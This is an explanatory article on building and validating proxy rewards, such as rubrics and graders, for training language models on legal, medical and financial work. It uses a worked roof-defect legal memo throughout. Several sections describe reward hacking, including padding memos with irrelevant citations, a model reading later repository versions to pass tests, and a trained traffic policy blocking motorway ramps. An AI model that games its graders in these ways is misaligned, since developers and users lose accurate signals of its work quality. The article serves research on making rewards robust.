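# Proxy rewards for professional work that cannot be checked automatically: how they are built, validated and broken by training

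## Why some professional work has no automatic check

A proxy reward is a score that a computer can produce for any piece of work, used in training an AI model as a substitute for the quality the developer actually wants. Developers need such scores because much of their training now uses reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For some tasks, a computer can easily produce the score by comparing a sum with the right answer or running a program against tests. It cannot check a legal memo, a research report or medical advice this way, because they have no answer key.

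Junior lawyers often write memos like one advising a company on whether it can still sue the contractor who built its warehouse roof. The contractor handed over the roof in March 2020, the company found leaks in November 2023, and in 2024 the contractor sent an email offering to "sort it out". It is now June 2026. Suppose the law sets a limitation period of six years for bringing the claim, counted from handover, with a later start for defects that the owner could not reasonably have found. The company is three months late if the period runs from handover, but has until November 2029 if it runs from discovery. The lawyer has to advise the client which count a court would probably adopt, how sure they are, whether the email matters and what to do now.

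Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 17 times 24 is 408, and running a sorting function on a thousand test lists shows whether it orders them correctly. But judging the roof memo takes a reader who knows enough law to notice what is missing. The memo is an unverifiable output, meaning one with no quick, reliable and agreed check of overall quality. The term is a little misleading, since senior lawyers judge such memos all the time, but they cannot judge every attempt in a training run.

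### Four reasons for a missing check

One reason is that a task can have many good answers. A lawyer might write a single page that opens with the advice to file at once, while a colleague works through the discovery rule for six pages and reaches the same advice, and both could serve the client well. Older automatic measures of text quality handle this badly because they count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that an answer can differ from the reference without being worse.

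Sometimes only experts can judge whether work is good. A fluent memo that overlooks the discovery rule looks fine to a layperson. Bansal (2026) describes the same difficulty in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. At the asset manager Vanguard, a model rewrites users' queries before it searches a large collection of financial documents, and only a subject-matter expert can tell whether a rewritten query is good. Such experts have little time, and their verdict is a matter of degree rather than a yes or no.

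The result may also come too late. A court could decide whether the roof claim was in time, but perhaps years after the memo, and it never will if the parties settle. Even a ruling would be weak evidence of the memo's quality, because the company might win after bad advice if the contractor's lawyers overlooked the issue. Medicine has a similar problem. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), a check on the last action alone can reward a model that reached the right answer by a procedure that would fail if the details of the case changed.

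Finally, experts disagree about what counts as good. Two experienced lawyers may accept every rule in the memo and still differ on whether it should urge a client to sue on a 40 per cent chance of winning. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) describes how clinicians can choose different, equally defensible first treatments for the same cancer patient, so the treatment in the medical record may not be the only right one. Disagreement is a harder problem than variety, because a grader could learn to accept very different memos if lawyers agreed that they were all good, but it has no settled standard to learn when lawyers disagree.

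Separating these reasons is useful because money solves only some of them. A developer can pay lawyers for more hours, but it cannot make a court rule sooner, and hiring a tenth lawyer may only add another opinion. The online essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the usual split between "easy-to-verify" and "hard-to-verify" work to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader of the essay replied that tasks that are merely expensive to verify should be treated separately, since AI will probably take them over much sooner than the rest. That is a forecast, but the reasoning is sound because these tasks can still be checked, even if checking is expensive.

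### Degrees of verifiability

*Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on how to test AI systems, calls a task "fuzzy" to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether the goal has been met. The roof memo has both problems to some degree. "Advise the client" is an unclear goal, and even if the goal were precise, the reader would still have to decide whether the advice was right.

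Tasks within one profession can differ widely in how easily they can be checked. In medicine, *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) lists several projects that train on closed questions and check the answers directly, and notes that researchers use a language model as judge where they cannot easily verify an answer. Software is not fully checkable either. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use training tasks for AI models. One researcher told them that many programs may pass the same tests even though some reflect better engineering decisions. Tests show only that the code runs correctly on the cases tried, while professional programmers also care about those decisions.

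A single output can also mix checkable and uncheckable parts, as the roof memo does.

| Part of the memo | What could check it |
|---|---|
| The final date, given a start date | Date arithmetic |
| Existence of each case and accuracy of each quotation | A search of a legal database |
| Whether a case supports the point it accompanies | A legally trained reader, or a model in that role |
| The choice between handover and discovery as the start | An experienced lawyer now, or a court years later |
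| Whether the advice suits this company | The company and its lawyer, who may differ |

A developer could already automate the checks in the top two rows. Training a model on those rows alone would reward it for correct dates and citations but not for good advice. The lower rows cover most of the value to the client, and they are slow to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay.

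### How reinforcement learning uses a score

A language model receives a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the choice involves chance, the same request can produce a different answer each time. In reinforcement learning, researchers call the request the prompt and the model the policy, because the model is in effect a rule for choosing what to do.

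In each round of training, the developer gives the policy a prompt, such as the facts of the roof dispute, and samples several answers. The grader gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its probabilities, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader can be a few lines of code for arithmetic, but for a memo it is usually another language model, which papers also call a judge or a verifier.

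This differs from supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a good memo. One good example is enough for imitation. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees explained that reinforcement learning requires several attempts that differ enough to provide a signal. In its basic form, reinforcement learning doesn't give the model a better memo to copy, so the model can learn about quality only from the scores.

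Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm of this kind, and one step of it is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose the policy writes four memos on the roof:

- Memo A sets out both possible start dates and advises the company to file immediately. The grader gives it 0.8.
- Memos B and C are competent but vague about what to do next. Each gets 0.6.
- Memo D applies the wrong limitation period and gets 0.4.

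GRPO converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage $A_i$, which measures how far the answer stands above or below its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The mean is 0.6, so the four differences from it are 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. Their squares average 0.02, so the standard deviation is about 0.14. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.41 for memo A, 0 for B and C, and −1.41 for D. The update makes the tokens in memo A more likely and those in memo D less likely, while B and C contribute nothing to the update. In this simple form, every token in a memo has the same advantage. If memo A contained a wrong citation that the grader missed, the update would reinforce it along with the good advice.

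Only score differences within the group affect what the model learns. If a lenient grader added 0.1 to all four scores, the advantages would stay the same. If the scores were 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58, the advantages would again be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, because dividing by the standard deviation scales small gaps to the same size as large ones. A trivial distinction between answers can therefore change the policy as much as a serious error that the grader detects. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of imperfect graders on medical, financial and legal tasks, uses this standardisation, so changing the grader in that study affects what the model learns only through the standardised advantages.

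If all four memos earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that step. This happens often when the reward is pass or fail. Bansal gives it as a reason to prefer graded rewards in finance, where experts judge work by degree anyway. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If none of the sampled roof memos mentions the contractor's email, even a perfect grader deducts the same amount from each for the omission, so that step does not train the policy to mention it.

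### Verifiable rewards and why mathematics and code came first

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the version in which a fixed rule or program computes the reward. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its usual territory: mathematics, where software can compare expressions or check proofs; code, with its tests; formal logic; factual questions with answers in a database; and games that someone wins or loses. With the sign turned round so that higher is better, the textbook's objective is to maximise

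$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

Here $y$ is the policy's answer, $y^*$ is the known solution, and "verify" typically returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and sampled answers. The last term measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has drifted from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this training, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Some developers omit this term.

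Fixed rules are attractive because they are harder to fool than learned judges. Developers had earlier relied mainly on reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Wolfe argues that exact checks let developers train for longer and on more data with less risk that the model would learn to exploit its grader, but that the need for such checks also limits the method to a few fields. Mathematics already had problems with known answers, and code already had programs with tests. Barber and Denain date this wave of training to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on such problems, and add that mathematics tasks are especially easy to produce because they need no simulated software.

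Even exact checks are imperfect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that verifiable rewards have no reward-model error, but that a model may still find incorrect solutions that pass the check. The people Barber and Denain spoke to consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task, at the top of their quality criteria. One gave the example of a model that looks through later versions of a code repository. A test suite is therefore also a proxy for working software, though a much closer one than anything now available for the roof memo.

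Wei generalized the pattern into what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training AI on a task is directly proportional to the ease of checking solutions to it. He names five conditions: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions by quality. With a lawyer as the checker, the roof memo fails on speed and scale, and does poorly on agreement and tracking quality. It does best on ranking, since a lawyer can often tell which of two memos is better. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, likewise treats verifiability as the best predictor of what AI will do well. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says a task should be one that can be restarted, attempted many times and rewarded. A model can restart the roof memo and write it many times, but there is no reward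 for its attempts.

Wei's claim is better read as a rule of thumb than as a law. He offers no unit for measuring verifiability, and his main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of them easy to check. He also observes that hard-to-check benchmarks tend not to become popular, so his evidence includes few tasks on which the claim could fail. His explanation of why the claim should hold is more persuasive. He argues that a fast, accurate check allows many training updates that each carry a lot of information, and the arithmetic of GRPO supports this.

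He also says that people can make some tasks easier to check by preparing before anyone attempts them. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good tests spare a programmer from reading the code line by line. For other tasks, preparation helps but doesn't make checking automatic. A lawyer could write down in advance what a good roof memo must contain, which is the idea behind a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. But a person or a model would still have to read each memo and decide whether it met them.

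### Rewards for finance, law and health

Anthropic is hiring people to work on this problem. Its *Research Engineer, Domain Scaling* role is on a team that aims to make its model Claude "world-class" at knowledge work in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, and the duties include designing reward signals and catching reward hacking. The *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator* role covers training on office work, including building financial models, and calls for rubric-based evaluation that holds up against reward hacking. The *Research Engineer, Reward Models Platform* role involves building tools to compare preference models, rubrics and programmed rewards, which suggests that the company has not settled on one of them.

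OpenAI is hiring for similar work. Its *Researcher, Artifacts* role concerns models that produce documents, spreadsheets, slide decks and reports, and includes work on graders and reward signals. The *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Health* role involves reinforcement learning on real health problems, and the *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* role includes studying how reliable the company's evaluation methods are and how much their results vary. Job advertisements are evidence of what companies intend and pay for, but not of which rewards went into any released model or whether those rewards worked.

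The health vacancy comes closest to describing the underlying difficulty. It is for someone to help establish that AI improves real health outcomes, not just that it gives impressive answers. The roof memo needs the same kind of evidence. A developer who wants to train on it must find a replacement for the missing check, then find out whether memos that score higher on the replacement give better advice.

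## When a measurement can stand in for quality

A computer can quickly count the authorities (cases and statutes) that a legal memo cites. Dividing that count by the number of pages gives a proxy for the memo's target quality, which is what a competent lawyer or the client would think of it with full information. The proxy is crude but has some basis, because lawyers who research carefully usually find more to cite. Its validity depends on what the developer uses it for. People often confuse three claims: that the proxy ranks existing memos correctly, that it picks a good memo from many candidates, and that it stays correct after a model has trained to raise it.

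### Ranking, selecting and training

Suppose partners at a law firm mark 200 old memos, and the memos with more authorities per page usually get higher marks. That supports the ranking claim, and developers often check their graders this way. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, observes that standard validation checks whether a grader agrees with people about individual outputs, or whether a test ranks different models as people do. He argues that neither result shows whether a change that raises the score will help users.

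A proxy that ranks almost every pair of memos correctly can still be a bad way to pick the best one. Two hundred memos form 19,900 pairs, and each memo appears in only 199 of them. If the proxy put the worst memo first and ordered the rest perfectly, it would get 99 per cent of the pairs right, but a developer who picked the top scorer would get the worst memo. If the proxy were authorities cited per page, that memo might be a single page that lists thirty cases and gives no advice.

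Suppose the developer discards every memo without a recommendation, and picking the top scorer then works well. Training can still go wrong, because it changes what the model writes, while selection only chooses among memos the model already writes. Adding an irrelevant case to a paragraph always raises the score, so GRPO would reinforce memos with a few more irrelevant cases each round, until the discovery rule was hard to find among cases about unrelated buildings. The untrained model seldom wrote like that, so neither the firm's old memos nor the 200 candidates would have exposed the problem.

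### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have the same difficulty. A trial of a heart drug should ideally count deaths, but this can take years and thousands of patients, so researchers often use a quicker measure. In *Informed decision‐making*, Weir and Taylor (2022) use the standard term "surrogate endpoint" for a biological marker or intermediate result that substitutes for how a patient feels, functions or survives.

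The best-known failure concerns extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these beats are a risk factor for cardiac death after a heart attack, and that doctors often treat them with drugs. Suppressing the beats seemed likely to save lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether it did. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial gave encainide or flecainide to 755 patients and a placebo to 743, all of whom had at least six extra beats an hour.

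After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 (3.5 per cent) on the placebo, as NEJM Journal Watch reported. Two-thirds of the deaths came from arrhythmia, which doctors had hoped to reduce. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs did suppress the extra beats, which were the surrogate, and that a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, in 1992, because more patients on the drug were dying.

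*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines what statisticians call the surrogate paradox as a case in which a treatment improves the surrogate but harms patients overall, even though better surrogate values go with better outcomes. One explanation, given for cancer trials in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, is that a treatment can also affect survival other than through the surrogate, such as by causing a lethal side effect. Training can have side effects too. Rewarding a model for the number of authorities it cites per page might teach it to shorten its analysis as well as cite more, since both raise the score.

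### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates. A surrogate is valid, on his definition, if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid way to test whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition, which Weir and Taylor give in symbols, is

$$\lambda_T(t \mid S(t), Z) = \lambda_T(t \mid S(t))$$

Here $T$ is the true outcome, such as death, and $\lambda_T$ is the rate at which it occurs at time $t$. $S(t)$ is the surrogate and $Z$ is the treatment. The condition means that once you know the surrogate, also knowing the patient's treatment doesn't help you predict the risk. Prentice also required that the surrogate predict the outcome, and that any effect of treatment on the surrogate change the average risk. If extra heartbeats had met these conditions, the patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed would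 have died less often than those on the placebo.

For the roof memo, $T$ is target quality, $S$ is authorities per page, and $Z$ records whether the model wrote the memo before or after training. In a large set of memos with five authorities per page, half written before training and half after, the main condition holds only if lawyers find the two halves equally good. It fails if the trained model reaches five by padding its memos with unnecessary authorities.

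Few proxies could meet Prentice's main requirement, because the surrogate has to account for everything the treatment does to the outcome. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Later statisticians therefore asked how strong a surrogate is. Weir and Taylor describe two measures. One is how closely the surrogate tracks the outcome among individual patients. The other, trial-level surrogacy, is how closely a treatment's effect on the surrogate tracks its effect on the outcome across many trials. Trial-level surrogacy is closer to what a developer needs.

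Schultzberg applies it to AI products and proves that a proxy can satisfy it but fail Prentice's condition, or the reverse. To use it for memos, a developer would treat each training run as a trial and compare the rise in authorities per page with the change in lawyers' marks. This takes many runs, each carefully marked. Noise in the measurements also makes a proxy look worse than it is. In Schultzberg's worked illustration, the proxy explains 60 per cent of the variation in outcomes but appears to explain only 24 per cent in the raw data. Noise does not account for every weak relationship, however. When he examined 183 interventions from the archive of experiments run by the website Upworthy, the relationship between proxy and outcome was weak even though both were measured precisely. Under his decision rule, all 183 would have needed a live test.

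*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a less demanding check that covers one model at a time. It converts a grader's scores into predictions of a more trusted verdict, then uses a small sample of trusted verdicts on each new model to test whether the predictions are still right on average. On 4,961 user prompts, the predictions stayed accurate on average for a near-copy of the original model, a premium model and one with a reworked prompt. For a model deliberately made unhelpful, the predictions were 0.31 too high, which the check detected. The trusted verdicts came from GPT-5 instead of people, and none of these models had trained against the grader, which would be a harder test.

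### Construct validity

The quality of a memo can't be counted the way deaths in a heart trial can. Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as personality, which they call constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it claims to measure. Psychologists have no true value to compare the test with, so they look for indirect evidence, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists the main kinds. A test has face validity if it looks plausible, and content validity if it covers every important part of the construct. It has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it does not also track unrelated things. Authorities per page looks plausible and might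 agree with partners' marks, but it leaves out the advice, and a wide margin changes the score without changing the memo. These checks can rule out a bad proxy early, but researchers usually make them on outputs that nobody has yet optimised, so passing them does not establish the training claim.

### Goodhart's law in four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, and people now apply it to almost any target that backfires. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the collapse can happen.

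In the **regressional** variant, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. The memo with the most authorities per page may come from a careful researcher, but it may also have small type and narrow margins, which fit more text on a page. Its quality is probably good, but less exceptional than its score.

The **extremal** variant occurs when optimisation pushes scores so high that their usual relationship to quality no longer holds. Between one and five authorities per page, more may well mean better research, but twenty leave no room for reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating beyond the data, and describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional error because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

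The **causal** variant arises when someone raises the score without changing what normally produces it. Careful research leads to both good advice and many citations, so the two are correlated, but adding ten citations to a finished memo doesn't improve its advice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for learned graders. If informative answers tend to be longer, a grader may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

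The **adversarial** variant requires someone with different goals who responds to the measure. A junior lawyer whose bonus depends on the number of authorities cited might cite three reports of the same case as three cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not measure this variant because its models were too weak to manipulate a grader strategically, and it warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

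A single training run can involve several variants, but they are worth separating because they need different remedies. A developer who knows how noisy the score is can correct for regressional error with arithmetic. That kind of correction doesn't help when a model pastes in citations instead of doing the research.

### Quality plus noise

The arithmetic is easiest when the proxy score is $P = Q + N$, where $Q$ is quality and $N$ is random noise, both measured from their averages. We assume that $Q$ and $N$ are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same variance.

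Suppose a memo scores 4 points above average. Some of that is quality and the rest is noise, and together they must add up to 4. Since $Q$ and $N$ have identical distributions, neither is likely to have contributed more than the other, so the expected contribution of each is 2. The memo's expected quality is therefore 2 points above average. With unequal variances the formula is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid P = p] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_N^2}\, p$$

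where $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$ are the variances of quality and noise. If the noise had three times the variance of quality, the same memo would be only 1 point better than average. Selection still pays in either case. With equal variances, a memo 8 points above average on the proxy has an expected quality of 4, so the developer gets half of what the score promises but always gains by choosing a higher one.

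That reassurance depends on errors following a bell curve, which makes extreme errors very rare. Some noise has heavy tails, meaning the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger. Suppose quality varies by only a few points, but a formatting fault in one memo in a thousand makes the grader add 100 points. A memo that scores 100 above average almost certainly has the fault, and its expected quality is only average, so the developer would have done better to choose the memo that scored 4.

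Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a proxy's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of the outputs that qualify falls back to the average as the developer demands ever higher scores. If the error is instead light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, the proxy and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

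Kwa and his co-authors also sampled the scores of two fairly small reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly encouraging, but the proof that light-tailed noise is harmless assumes that errors are independent of quality, which the researchers think is probably false in practice. A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the score, for example between 0 and 1. This limits how much one fault can raise a memo's score, but the model can still learn to produce that fault in every memo.

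### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a developer could be certain that raising a proxy will never lower quality. They compare policies by their average reward, written $J$. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

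Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would raise the proxy but give the developer less of what they want. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their main theorem is that, among all possible policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A proxy is therefore hackable even if its only flaw is that it gives equal scores to outputs of different quality. Suppose a grader gives 1 to both an excellent memo worth 10 and a passable one worth 5, and 0 to a useless memo worth 0. A model that always writes the passable memo averages 1 on the proxy and 5 in quality. A model that writes the excellent memo 90% of the time and the useless one otherwise averages 0.9 on the proxy and 9 in quality. Training on this proxy could replace the better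 model with the worse one, even though the grader never scores a worse memo above a better one.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that already do well. Unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward exist when the choice is among a finite set of policies, such as a few saved versions of a model, but a developer still has to find one. It is therefore safe to assume that every practical proxy for professional work is hackable.

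Skalse and colleagues say that their definition of a hackable proxy is arguably too strict, and that training on such a proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. A proxy counts as hackable if any change from one policy to another would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to make that change. Developers therefore cannot use the theorem to decide which of two imperfect proxies is better. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, training on deliberately imperfect proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues advise limiting how hard training optimizes a proxy and validating the resulting model before using it.

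Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition of reward hacking that a developer can test. The proxy need only correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before training. Hacking occurs if the trained policy earns a lower true reward than the base policy did. In their traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as cars drove normally. A policy trained to raise average speed learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic already on the road moved freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The true reward, based on total commuting time, fell from about −2,280 to −57,380.

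Training without safeguards produced a worse policy than the base policy in all five of their environments, one of which used a language model. They chose settings where hacking was likely, so the results don't show how often hacking happens in general. The equivalent test for the roof memo would be to give lawyers memos from before and after training, without saying which are which, and ask which give the client better advice.

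## Rubrics: quality written down as a weighted checklist

A partner who marks the roof memo already looks for particular things, such as the right limitation period and clear advice on what to do next. A rubric puts them in writing as weighted criteria for one task or a class of tasks. In its simplest form, a criterion is a statement that a grader can find true or false of an output, and its weight is the number of points the output gains or loses when the statement is true. A short rubric for the roof memo might look like this:

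| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States the correct limitation period, including the later start for hidden defects | +5 |
| Cites the controlling case, which lower courts have to follow | +3 |
| Recommends filing the claim immediately | +2 |
| Relies on a case that a later court has overruled | −4 |

A memo that meets the first two criteria and avoids the overruled case earns 8 of the 10 points. Padding it with irrelevant cases earns no more points, so the rubric is already a better proxy than the number of authorities cited per page.

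The idea comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapts three levels of detail from school assessment to language models. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no statements, as the roof rubric does.

### From general principles to a checklist for each task

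Early written standards were general. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes training a less harmful assistant with a short list of principles instead of human labels for harmful answers. A developer who wanted different behaviour could rewrite the principles without collecting new labels. But a principle broad enough to cover every request can't mention the discovery rule, so it does little to help a grader tell a good roof memo from one that is merely fluent.

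Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, generated a separate checklist for each of 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. They had four small models answer each instruction, then asked a larger model to list the ways such answers could fail and to weight each item from 0 to 100. The larger model then scored new answers on each item, and they averaged 25 of its scores to reduce noise. If a short program could check an item exactly, such as whether a sentence contains a required word, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. They treated the answer with the higher weighted average as the better of each pair, and trained the model to make it more likely relative to the worse one.

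Training on the checklist improved the model on all five benchmarks, which none of the alternative rewards did. On InFoBench, which measures how many of an instruction's requirements an answer meets, the checklist raised the model's score from 78.1 to 84.1, while the same grader with a nearly identical prompt but no checklist lowered it to 76.1. However, InFoBench favours the checklist because both count requirements. On AlpacaEval, which compares whole answers, training on a conventional reward model gave a score of 44.8, compared with 36.2 for the checklist.

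Reward models were also better than the checklist at picking the better of two existing answers, but training against them generally produced worse models. A developer who chose between the two rewards by ranking accuracy alone would have ended up with the worse model on most of these benchmarks.

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used more than 10,000 rubrics. Some applied to a single prompt, while others covered a whole type of task or served as an "anchor" for a style of writing. Many were analytic, with a grader scoring several dimensions on a scale such as 1 to 5. After training on about 5,000 examples, a 30-billion-parameter model's average score across seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following rose from 65.3 to 70.5. This is evidence that rubrics can train tone as well as facts, although tone is a small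 part of what clients pay professionals such as lawyers for.

### Rubrics as Rewards, step by step

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to questions in medicine and science, using a separate rubric for each question and training with GRPO.

**Writing the criteria.** A strong language model reads the question together with a reference answer, which stands in for an expert's guidance. It writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake. One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The two essential criteria are that the response applies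 the formula and recommends about 150. Less important criteria cover the reason for a partial dose and the steps of the calculation. The medical and scientific datasets each contain about 20,000 questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question, close to the minimum of 7.

The policy, a model with 7 billion parameters, writes 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini grades them. In explicit aggregation, the grader gives a yes or no on each criterion and a formula adds up the verdicts, with weights of 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls, so a developer can see which criteria produced a score. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric, decides how to trade off the criteria and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

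After training the policy on these scores, the researchers compared the result with those from three simpler rewards: a 1-to-10 rating with no rubric, a rating from a grader that also saw the reference answer, and a fixed rubric with four general criteria (correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness).

Implicit aggregation did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31 per cent over the plain rating on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The fixed rubric did worse because its criteria missed what each question required.

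A smaller experiment separates the possible causes. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain 1-to-10 rating | 23.9% |
| Rating with the reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, guided by the reference answer | 35.9% |

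Showing the grader the reference answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the table's first and last rows. A rubric written without that answer scores only 0.3 points higher than the reference-based rating, although the paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better. The table gives no margins of error, so a gap that small may be due to chance.

Expert knowledge is only part of the explanation. In a related test, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics without seeing any reference answers, and the policy trained on them still scored 31.9 per cent. A model that small is unlikely to know much medicine that GPT-4o mini doesn't, which suggests that having a list of specific things to check helps a grader in itself.

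GPT-4o mini graded the HealthBench answers in both training and the final evaluation, so the policies may partly have learned to write answers that this model scores highly. The policies trained on rewards without a rubric had the same advantage, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves the absolute scores in doubt. The gain was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which avoids the problem because it has an answer key. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) later tested the method with a newer policy and a different grader. HealthBench rose from 41.9 to 47.5 and GPQA-Diamond from 49.7 to 51.6. The largest gain on any of the paper's seven benchmarks, from 54.2 to 65.0, was on Gunjal and colleagues' own medical dataset.

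### Adding up the verdicts

Researchers who agree on the criteria can still combine them differently, and penalties cause most of the trouble. Let $s_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $z_j$ be 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Zhu and colleagues add the signed points and divide by the positive weights:

$$R_{\text{signed}} = \frac{\sum_j s_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,s_j>0} s_j}$$

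In the explicit version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, an output instead earns points for each pitfall it avoids. In the same notation, this means dividing by the sum of all the weights with their signs removed:

$$R_{\text{credit}} = \frac{\sum_{j:\,s_j>0} s_j z_j + \sum_{j:\,s_j<0} |s_j|\,(1-z_j)}{\sum_j |s_j|}$$

The roof rubric has 10 positive points and a 4-point penalty, so the two denominators are 10 and 14. The last column of the table below shows what happens if relying on an overruled case reduces the whole score to zero instead.

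| Output | Signed sum | Avoided errors credited | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right period and controlling case, no next step, no overruled case | 8/10 = 0.8 | 12/14 ≈ 0.86 | 0.8 |
| Meets all three positive criteria but relies on the overruled case | 6/10 = 0.6 | 10/14 ≈ 0.71 | 0 |
| Blank page | 0/10 = 0 | 4/14 ≈ 0.29 | 0 |

Crediting avoided errors gives a blank page 0.29 for not citing a bad case. Under standard GRPO, this adds no incentive to write nothing, because the two formulas give the same training signal. For this rubric, the second score is always (10 × the first score + 4) / 14, and GRPO removes both the scaling and the shift when it standardises scores within the group. If these three outputs formed a group, their advantages would be about +0.98, +0.39 and −1.37 under either formula.

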